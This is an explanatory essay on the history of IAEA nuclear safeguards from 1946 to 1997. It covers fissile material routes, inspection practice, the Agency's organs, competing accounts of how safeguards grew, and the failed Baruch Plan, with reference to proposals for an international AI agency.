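# How the IAEA and nuclear safeguards evolved, 1946 to 1997, and what "IAEA for AI" proposals take from it

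## Nuclear material, safeguards and the IAEA: the basics

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and employs about 2,500 people, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Its checks are called safeguards, and they use accounts, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections to show whether nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use. The first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors and the material in them. By 1997 the IAEA had a legal instrument for finding nuclear work that a government had hidden. Proposals for an international body to oversee advanced AI often take the IAEA as their model, partly because this history seems to show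 that an agency can start weak and gain stronger tools later.

### Fissile material and the two routes to it

A nuclear explosive works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, which releases more neutrons (two in the K=1 Project's example in *Nuclear Weapons 101*), and those split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape, or collide at the wrong speed or angle, so below a certain amount of material, called the critical mass, the reaction cannot sustain itself. Material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction is called fissile material. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined ready for use.

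That makes fissile material the bottleneck. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), three safeguards veterans from Australia, Russia and the United States, point out in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that no state can make a nuclear weapon without nuclear material. Inspectors can monitor this material in ways they cannot monitor knowledge of bomb design, because they can visit the industrial plants needed to produce the material and can count and weigh what those plants make.

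One route is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, according to *Highly enriched uranium and plutonium elimination programs* (Podvig, 2011). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. An enrichment plant, which today usually uses fast-spinning centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235 by exploiting the slight difference in weight between the two. The level of enrichment depends on the purpose. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which relays an Associated Press report, gives 4.5% for the fuel at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station, and 90% for a bomb.

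The distance between those two figures is shorter than it looks. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 143 kg of natural uranium, 22 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, 1.7 kg at 60%, or 1.1 kg at 90%. Leaving losses aside, a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed about 85% of the material that must be removed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade uranium. This is why *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) describes 60% as a short step from a bomb. By an IAEA yardstick, the 440.9 kg that Iran held at 60% before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

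The other route is plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes two stages: irradiating uranium in a reactor, then reprocessing the spent fuel. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the intensely radioactive fuel rods and chemically separates the plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, grades plutonium by its content of an unwanted isotope, plutonium-240. Less than 7% counts as weapons-grade, and 19% or more as reactor-grade. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb, though the Center adds that advanced programmes can use as little as 3.5 kg.

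Both routes use plants that also have civilian uses. The centrifuges that make power-reactor fuel can make weapons-grade uranium if the operator keeps feeding the product back through them. Any reactor burning uranium fuel makes some plutonium, and separated plutonium can be used in reactor fuel. According to IEER's *Fissile Material Basics*, the West Valley site in New York did both civilian and military reprocessing between 1966 and 1972. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that India used its breeder reactor programme (a breeder makes more fissile material than it burns) as civilian cover and obtained a reprocessing plant that then served its weapons programme.

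The technical term for all this is dual use, and it shapes everything about safeguards. A centrifuge hall proves little about its owner's intentions. What can give them away is the flow of material: how much goes in, how much comes out, and where it goes next. The thing inspectors most want to catch is diversion, the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or to an unknown purpose. (Guarding the material against thieves and terrorists is a separate job, which belongs to each state. The IAEA helps on request but has no authority over it.)

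### What a safeguards agreement is

The IAEA can inspect a state and apply safeguards there only under an agreement with that state. As Carlson and colleagues describe these agreements, the state promises not to use the nuclear material or equipment in question for weapons, the IAEA agrees to verify that promise, and the agreement sets out the procedures for verification. A group of states can also sign an agreement, as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, did in 1973.

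Agreements differ mainly in how much they cover. JAEA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, has tabulated the IAEA's results for 2024, when 190 states had an agreement in force:

| Type of agreement | What it covers | States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities, plus wider reporting and access | 137 |
| Comprehensive only | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | 45 |
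| Voluntary offer | Facilities that a recognised nuclear-weapon state puts forward | 5 |
| Item-specific | Particular facilities or shipments | 3 |

The comprehensive agreements follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The agreements share a template, INFCIRC/153. INFCIRC stands for "information circular", an IAEA document series, and the successive safeguards rules are known by their numbers in that series. The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement from 1997. According to PNNL, a United States national laboratory that trains people in safeguards, the Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access than the template does, so that inspectors have a better chance of finding undeclared activities. These are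 nuclear material or work that a state was obliged to report and did not.

The two smaller groups are the exceptions to the NPT's rule. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and does not require comprehensive agreements from them. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across all five. The item-specific group consists of India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty (Energy Jobline 2025, reposting the IAEA's findings). Three NPT members had still not brought their required comprehensive agreements into force.

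### What an inspector does on a visit

An inspection team usually has two to ten members. *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*, by Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei, follows a team through its day. The team clears security in about half an hour, meets the operator and state officials, and goes through the facility's nuclear material records. This is material accountancy, a form of bookkeeping in which opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal closing stock. The inspectors then put on protective clothing and go inside for four to six hours with up to 15 kg of equipment, most of which they must carry by hand to avoid contamination.

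The inspectors' work there depends on the plant. For a reactor, *A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) describes a route from the seals on the reactor to the fresh fuel store, then the spent fuel pond, and finally the surveillance cameras. At the pond, the inspectors stand on a bridge above the water. One identifies the fuel assemblies through a special camera while another compares them with the state's reports, and they may ask the operator to move an assembly for a closer look. They can also use a viewing device that detects Cerenkov radiation, the glow that irradiated fuel gives off under water.

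The IAEA lists several methods of increasing precision for measuring nuclear material. Inspectors count and weigh items. They use radiation detectors to find out whether a container holds nuclear material, or how much, without opening it. For the most accurate result, they take a small sample for laboratory analysis, which destroys the sample.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If a seal on a cask is intact, nobody should have opened the cask since the last inspection, and the inspectors need not measure its contents again. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes one type, the COBRA seal, with about 1,000 in use. A camera records each seal's unique signature at installation, and inspectors compare that image with a new one on later visits. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to the IAEA's laboratory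 at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to partner laboratories, which search it for minute traces of nuclear material. These swipes can reveal material that nobody has recorded, while the other techniques mostly test the state's own account of what it has.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state has a say in who inspects it. The Director General proposes each inspector to the government in writing, and the government has 30 days to answer. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) pointedly describes this as the inspected approving the inspectors. INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to keep the number, length and intensity of inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards.

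The inspectorate is small. In 2021, about 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field, or some 52 days each. The total was similar in 2025. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field that year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. That is an average of around ten inspector-days per location.

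### The IAEA's organs and the road to the Security Council

The Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, divides power among three bodies. *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the text. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects part of the Board of Governors. It can discuss anything within the Statute's scope, but on most matters it can only make recommendations.

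The Board of Governors makes the main decisions on safeguards. It has 35 members and meets five times a year. The General Conference elects 22 of them by region for two-year terms. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13, which are the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced state in each region not represented among those ten. These 13 seats are filled every year, and states can hold them for consecutive terms, so the leading nuclear states can stay on the Board indefinitely. No governor has a veto. Most decisions require a simple majority of those voting, and the budget requires a two-thirds majority.

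The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. The Director General heads it and is appointed by the Board for four years, with the General Conference's approval. Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government, although the Director General answers to the Board, which is made up of governments.

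Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to fix the breach at once, and it must report the case to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board's own penalties are modest. It can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of all states or authorise force, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The full process is rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

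Iran's case shows how much politics fits between the steps. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Statute sets no deadline for the report to New York, and in practice it took a second resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the original finding to June 2026, but the September resolution itself, as Murphy reports it, cites the text of June 2025.)

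The Council then decides what to do, and any of its five permanent members can veto a binding measure. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and then passed a series of sanctions. In 2026 Russia and China opposed the report from the start. When the Council met to discuss it on 27 October, they voted against adopting the agenda but lost 11 to 2, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. They could veto sanctions, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

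### Turning points, 1946 to 1997

Published chronologies disagree on some of the early dates. *Years in Review*, the IAEA's anniversary chronology (Wedekind, 1997), dates the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to March 1946. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) dates it to June, which must be right, since the UN commission that received the plan first met on 14 June.

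| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which never reaches agreement. | Mayhew and colleagues |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. | Wedekind |
| 1957 | The IAEA's Statute enters into force on 29 July. | James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
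| 1961 | The Board approves the first safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26, for small reactors. | Carlson and colleagues |
| 1965–68 | INFCIRC/66 and its revisions extend the rules to larger reactors, reprocessing and fuel fabrication; the NPT opens for signature. | Carlson and colleagues |
| 1970–72 | The NPT enters into force, and the IAEA draws up and publishes the model comprehensive agreement, INFCIRC/153. | Carlson and colleagues |
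| 1991 | Inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War confirm an extensive secret weapons programme. | PNNL |
| 1992–93 | Inspectors find discrepancies in North Korea's first declaration; the IAEA starts Programme 93+2 to strengthen safeguards. | PNNL |
| 1997 | The Board approves the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. | PNNL |

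## Three explanations of how safeguards grew: plan, shock and bargain

Historians and former officials explain the growth of safeguards between 1961 and 1997 in three ways. The first is that the founders began with what states would accept and the agency extended it step by step. The second is that the agency's powers grew only after a failure came to light. The third is that the rules reflected the bargains that the suppliers of nuclear technology, its recipients and the two superpowers were willing to make. Which explanation is right matters for proposals to copy the IAEA, because only the first gives much reason to expect a weak agency to grow stronger in the ordinary course of its work.

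### Starting small on purpose

In the best-known phrase of the planned account, Scheinman (2005) writes in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* that the IAEA "wisely chose" to build its safeguards system incrementally, starting with small and simple facilities and moving to larger ones as needed. The young agency had less practical experience than the main nuclear suppliers, the United States, Canada, Britain and France. By 1968 it had rules for every kind of plant except enrichment plants, which only a few states had and nobody traded internationally.

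There is a sensible logic to this. Inspectors can make their mistakes on a research reactor, where little is at stake, and governments can get used to having them around. Each stage also leaves something for the next to use. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, notes that the facility rules of the 1960s gave the NPT a tested system on which to build comprehensive safeguards. (David Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's Statute and worked for the agency from 1957 to 1982.)

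Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the idea to a proposed International AI Agency, whose safeguards he thinks could also "evolve incrementally". He points to the IAEA's narrow first rules and to the thirteen years between its founding and INFCIRC/153. He suggests that growth might continue once it has started because existing structures create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. This is the most ambitious version of the planned account, because it implies that starting with weak safeguards does almost no harm.

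Scheinman's remark about the size of reactors praises only the facility rules up to 1968, so it doesn't support the claim that safeguards followed a plan from 1957 to 1997. He also gives a political reason for the slow pace of those rules. India and the Soviet Union saw no urgency and blocked early progress until a Japanese request in 1959 for help in obtaining reactor material forced the issue. He discusses the NPT in terms of the demands of industrial states, and the 1990s in terms of Iraq.

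### Reform after failure

Fischer, in *Looking back*, an essay for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary in 1987, called the stages of the agency's evolution "products of the times". In 1953 President Eisenhower wanted the agency to do four things: reduce American and Soviet stocks of fissile material, share that material out for peaceful use, safeguard it, and act as a clearing-house for nuclear information. By 1957, Fischer wrote, it had little prospect of doing any of them soon. The disarmament scheme was clearly not going to work, and there was a glut of nuclear material. Any material that was supplied came under other safeguards or none, and a UN conference in 1955 had already made most of the secrets public. The agency got by on technical assistance and promoting radioisotopes, neither of which, by Fischer's account, is mentioned in the Statute.

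Fischer's 1987 essay is evidence that outside events set the pace at which safeguards grew, which counts against the view that they followed a founding plan. But most of those events were favourable to the agency, including détente, the convergence of American and Soviet views on safeguards from 1963, and a surge of orders for power reactors. The essay does not show that failures drove the growth, and Fischer wrote it four years before the exposure of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the failure that most people now have in mind.

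Fischer makes the stronger claim in a later essay, reprinted in 2007, which says that the discovery in Iraq led to a "fundamental review" of the 1971 system. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who worked extensively in the IAEA's archives, makes the point more generally: "Often, it needed crisis to enable reform" (reply to reviewers of her book *Inspectors for Peace*, in Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*). She sees the same pattern elsewhere in the agency. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 gave it a new role in nuclear safety, and its nuclear security department grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of an illegal nuclear trading network in 2003.

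Scheinman describes how people in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that foreign intelligence services would spot a secret plant, or that the secret work would sooner or later show up as a discrepancy in the accounts of declared material. As long as nothing contradicted these assumptions, no government had to pay for more intrusive checks or accept them, which is why it took a crisis to change safeguards. Iraq contradicted the assumptions by running a weapons programme separate from its declared material.

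In a 1997 article in the IAEA's Bulletin, Fischer recalled that the secretariat had speculated informally about secret plants in the 1960s. Röhrlich likewise argues that the agency was aware of the problem but member states lacked the political will for stronger safeguards. So if the shock account is right, shocks work mainly by changing what governments will accept.

Not every shock leads to stronger safeguards. India's 1974 nuclear test used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for civilian purposes. According to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, two IAEA inspectors were in the country that morning, and one of them learned of the test from the newspapers at his hotel. Yet the fundamental review of the 1971 rules came only seventeen years later. Chernobyl's effect is also disputed. Toshihiro Higuchi, one of the reviewers in the roundtable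 by Rentetzi and colleagues, reads Röhrlich's own chapter on the accident as showing that it hardly changed the IAEA's role in nuclear safety. Anyone who explains the growth of safeguards by shocks needs to say in advance which failures will make governments act, or the explanation just picks out the ones that did.

### What states would accept

Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* also explains the bargaining account most clearly. She finds that states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

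The 1960s offer many examples. The Soviet Union at first likened IAEA safeguards to a spider's web for ensnaring developing countries, but in 1963 it came out in full support of them. Fischer attributes this change to détente, the Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which it had helped towards a bomb, and above all its worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. India and its supporters accepted safeguards only once they understood that they could not get American technology without them. Both shifts came from a change in what a government wanted or would have to do without, not from a recent failure of safeguards.

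The best evidence for the bargain explanation, though, is that inspectors lost some access under INFCIRC/153. The NPT needed West Germany and Japan to join, and both insisted on limits to inspection. INFCIRC/153 therefore had wider coverage than the previous rules, but it confined routine inspections to agreed points inside declared plants, a limit the previous rules had not set. This makes sense as a concession to get the two countries to join. An agency planning to extend its reach would not have chosen to lose access, and an exposed failure would not have led anyone to ask for less of it.

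Röhrlich and Reyes disagree about how fair the bargain was. Röhrlich argues in her book, quoted in the roundtable by Rentetzi and colleagues, that the agency must offer states "tangible benefits" to keep them in the safeguards regime, which is why technical cooperation has stayed so important. Reyes thinks the great powers mostly got what they wanted. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union produced identical drafts of the NPT and presented them to everyone else as settled. A treaty made that way is still a bargain, but mainly between those two countries.

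The bargain explanation is informative only when it identifies who gave up what, and in return for what. Because safeguards rest on agreements, every rule in use is one that some state accepted, so pointing to that acceptance does not explain why a particular rule was adopted.

### Planned growth and its lookalikes

Planned sequencing means that the people who built the earlier stage foresaw the later one and provided for it, as when a school's builders lay foundations strong enough for a second floor. A school that adds a classroom whenever enrolment rises is growing incrementally, and the people running it may not know how big it will become. A school that turns an oversized gymnasium into classrooms is making good use of space it happened to have. After thirty years, all three schools may look much the same from the outside.

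The facility rules of the 1960s were certainly incremental, but it is less clear whether anyone planned them. Scheinman's phrase "as needed" suggests that the agency was responding to existing plants. The rules left out enrichment because, as Fischer explained in the IAEA's Bulletin, the states without nuclear weapons had no enrichment plants yet. Leaving it out for that reason was reasonable, but it was nearly the opposite of providing for a later stage.

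At the 1956 conference that settled the Statute, the United States induced Thailand to propose a clause allowing member states to invite safeguards on their own plants and material. Fischer recalled that he and most of his colleagues thought this naive: "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" The IAEA now applies its NPT safeguards under that clause.

The negotiators could hardly have planned the later stages of safeguards. Fischer's recollection is good evidence of what the sceptics thought, but it doesn't establish what the Americans intended. Röhrlich, quoted by Reyes, finds more broadly that the founders "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" a global non-proliferation mandate. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, another review of her book, adds that the negotiators struggled to say how verification would work in practice at all.

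The evidence for the founders' foresight is also selective. Other clauses in the Statute authorise the IAEA to keep stores of fissile material and recruit guards for them. Fischer described these clauses in 1987 as long forgotten, and nobody cites them as evidence of foresight. If a founding text is broad enough, some of it will turn out to be useful, and a historian who looks only at the useful parts will overestimate how much its drafters foresaw.

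### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the accounts apart at any particular turn.

| Question | Plan predicts | Shock predicts | Bargain predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the later stage described beforehand? | Yes, by the people who built the earlier stage | No, or only by people whom governments ignored | Perhaps, as a demand that one side had to drop |
| Had an earlier text reserved the power? | Yes, for use when the agency was ready | No, or the power lay idle until the failure | Only as far as the parties would then agree, and later talks might narrow it |
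| Did drafting begin before or after the triggering event? | Before it, or with no need of one | Soon after an exposed failure | After a change in what states wanted or could offer |
| Who pushed, and what did the others receive? | The founders or the agency, with little to pay | Alarmed governments, with resisters giving way cheaply | States with something to gain, which paid in supplies, limits or exemptions |

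A description of a later stage supports the plan explanation only if someone with a say in the rules wrote it down at the time. The secretariat's informal talk about secret plants in the 1960s is not enough. Even a written description is not sufficient alone, as Eisenhower's four tasks show. If nobody described a later stage until just before it arrived, that counts heavily against the plan explanation. An early and detailed proposal counts against the shock explanation, unless governments had set it aside, in which case the question is what made them revive it.

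Reserved powers are harder to attribute to a single explanation. The Statute promised inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" under safeguards, and INFCIRC/153 then cut this back for routine visits, as the bargaining account would predict. But INFCIRC/153 also allowed special inspections, which go beyond the routine ones. Planning best explains this clause, because INFCIRC/153's architects knew that secret plants were possible and expected intelligence about them to trigger such inspections. Its use is better explained by crisis. According to Scheinman, apart from rare requests by states themselves, the IAEA did not invoke this power until North Korea's case in 1993.

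It helps to consider separately whether each measure drew on reserved powers. When the IAEA drew up its reforms in the 1990s, it judged that existing agreements already allowed some of them and that others needed new legal authority. If most of the important measures needed new authority, that seriously weakens the explanation that safeguards grew by plan.

A reform fits the shock account only if drafting began after an event that exposed something safeguards had missed. Work already under way before the event would count against this explanation, as would a long delay afterwards. Japan's request in 1959 set the first safeguards in motion, but it was not a shock in this sense, because Japan was a customer and nothing had gone wrong.

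A reform can follow a crisis without being caused by it. Iraq's programme came to light just as the Cold War was ending, and Fischer gives the end of the Cold War as the main reason why acceptance of safeguards reached a high point in the early 1990s. A reform drafted after 1991 therefore has two possible causes. One cause may also explain its timing and another its contents, since a crisis can bring governments to negotiate without determining what they agree to. Those who think the reform was planned can't give the crisis part of the credit so easily, because they have to believe that the reform would have come without it, even if some years later.

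The last question is where the bargaining account would be easiest to disprove. If states that had resisted a rule took on its full burden and got nothing in return, there was no bargain. What they got can be hard to identify because it need not be money or uranium. It can be a cap on inspections, a promise that competitors will face them too, or relief later on. The Additional Protocol is the reform people most often attribute to Iraq, but Scheinman reports that a number of important states backed it partly because they expected the IAEA to ease its routine accounting checks, which fell most heavily on countries with large nuclear industries.

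## The 1946 plans for international ownership and why they failed

On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada issued the Agreed Declaration on atomic energy. They offered to share basic science with any country that would do the same, but they would not share industrial know-how until somebody had devised "effective enforceable safeguards" against military use. They held it back because much of it was also needed to make bombs, as Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the United States Congress.

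They wanted a United Nations commission to draw up proposals and to work "by separate stages", each of which would build confidence for the next. The Soviet Union accepted the stages at a conference in Moscow that December, mainly in exchange for a close tie between the commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote.

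Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, had already sketched possible stages in a memorandum of November 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI and other technologies, summarises his plan. A UN agency would first spread scientific information and open basic research to foreign scientists. A UN inspection system would follow, while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The State Department's version allowed a new stage to start before the previous one had finished. Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

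### Why the consultants rejected inspection

In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out the American position. Acheson recruited a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the science and led the drafting of their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which came out in March.

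The consultants first considered the simplest arrangement, in which each country would run its own nuclear industry, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. They thought it would fail. Peaceful and military work share many of the same processes, so inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine to the finished product and judge what the operator intended. This would require a great many inspectors who knew the field as well as the people they were checking, or a cheat could exploit a discovery they had missed. Yet good scientists would not want to be policemen. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would also cause friction, and the consultants expected them to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

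The consultants' last objection was that a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme. They believed this suspicion would wreck any system that left dangerous plants under national control and relied only on inspection.

The consultants wanted to make a government's intent irrelevant. If only an international body may mine uranium or run a reactor that produces plutonium, a government caught doing either has broken the rules, whatever it says the material is for. Mining is also the first step in making a bomb, so other countries would have time to react. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and operate all the "dangerous" activities. It would also do research, including research on weapons, to stay ahead of cheats and attract able staff. Zaidi and Dafoe add that it would spread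 its plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

Governments and companies could run the "safe" activities (small research reactors, radioactive isotope production and power stations) under licence. This half of the plan relied on denaturing, which meant mixing other isotopes into nuclear fuel so that it would still run a reactor but not readily make a bomb. The consultants conceded that a country might reverse the process, but said this would take a large effort that others would notice. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, criticised the idea soon after publication, and it has never worked in practice.

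The plan for international ownership of uranium mines also rested on a weak premise. Experts in 1946 thought uranium ore was rare, which made owning all of it seem possible. By the 1950s it had proved more abundant, and Summerscales (2026) concludes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, that control of the mines was no longer workable. Even a signed treaty would therefore soon have needed major changes.

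The consultants kept some inspection, because somebody would still have to look for secret plants. They suggested that the International Court of Justice or a similar body might decide when there was enough evidence to investigate. They weren't very worried about secret plants, because they thought a whole programme from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard, both sat on Acheson's committee and thought the draft played down inspection too much.

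### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and his team, drawn largely from banking, revised it. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership of mines, and he replaced it with a looser "dominion", under which national and private operators could keep mining while the Authority owned the uranium and thorium they produced.

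The larger change Baruch wanted was to set fixed penalties for listed violations and to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Under the consultants' plan, the seizure of a plant would alert other countries, which could then act as they saw fit. Lilienthal admitted that this was only a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was unattainable. Truman approved both the penalties and the limit on the veto, and Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, at the commission's opening session.

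This was an odd cause for the United States. American officials had firmly supported the veto when they negotiated the UN Charter, because they would not let other countries send American troops into action. Critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, also doubted that the change would achieve anything, because if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would already have collapsed and the other countries could go to war without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. But Baruch had told the public how much the change mattered, which left him little room to drop it.

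Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament. Countries would sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries complied.

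Gromyko said very little about what control would consist of. When Soviet delegates later gave some details, they accepted periodic inspections of declared facilities but not permanently stationed inspectors, and they proposed almost nothing about undeclared plants. American officials complained that this was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports". The description also roughly fits the IAEA's routine inspections under INFCIRC/153, a quarter of a century later.

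### Controls first or disarmament first

The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before negotiating controls, and the Soviet side recognised that nothing guaranteed the two would then reach an agreement. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to an international authority while the United States still had its bombs and could keep making more.

The consultants had not planned to write a timetable, and their first draft said only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee insisted on stages. Bush, a member, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union kept its large armies, so a handover in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Acheson wanted the first stage to test good faith, with no second stage if anyone failed. The consultants feared that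 a section on stages would openly show distrust of the Soviet Union, but they reluctantly wrote it because they expected somebody else to do so if they refused.

The section they added separated the steps that the plan required from those that governments could negotiate. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials before it could do much else, but governments could negotiate when it would take over the American plants. Once the Authority was ready to run an activity, countries would have to hand over everything they knew about it, though knowledge of weapons could wait until a late stage. In his covering letter, Acheson stressed that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, although it would have to stop "at some stage".

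Baruch told the commission that the treaty should lay down the whole sequence of stages, and an American memorandum added that it should say when atomic weapons would become illegal. The commission's majority later proposed that the commission itself should decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The plan was never carried out, but no later safeguards scheme up to 1997 set out its own growth so explicitly. It was explicit only about the order of events, however, and the Americans never named a date for giving up their bombs, which was what the Soviet Union most wanted to know.

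The first step, a survey of raw materials, made matters worse because it would reveal where the Soviet Union had its uranium, while the United States gave up little and could still back out. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their ore, and the plan asked them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

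Smaller steps might have helped a little, but the United States could resume making bombs after stopping, while the Soviet Union could not take back information about where its mines and plants were. If the process had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have been worse off than if it had never joined, and the United States would still have had its arsenal.

### The commission's votes and its end

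A technical committee of the commission, which set politics aside, reported in October 1946 that it saw no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", since nearly all the information had come from the United States. The commission's first full report largely followed the American proposals. Ten members approved it in December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu makes clear that the commission held it.) Baruch and his team then resigned, and in March 1947 the Security Council sent the question back to the commission.

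In the second report, of September 1947, the majority tried to calm fears of an overbearing Authority. The Authority would hold nuclear material in trust for all the member states, and the treaty would fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries. The report also contained 21 proposals on inspections and surveys. Six dealt with the search for secret plants, including when inspectors would need a warrant and which national or international court could issue it. The commission had drafted these procedures for finding undeclared activities fifty years before the Additional Protocol.

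The second report also won ten votes. Poland abstained again, but this time the Soviet Union voted against, after the commission rejected its twelve amendments to the first report. Among other disputes, the delegates could not agree on how to define "destruction". The Soviets wanted to destroy the bombs, while the Americans said the danger lay in the nuclear material left over from them. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and the dispute between India and Pakistan, did not take up the report.

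In its third report, in May 1948, the UN commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly kept the talks going until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test, and then agreed to suspend them.

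### Could any version have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope of agreement, and that both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

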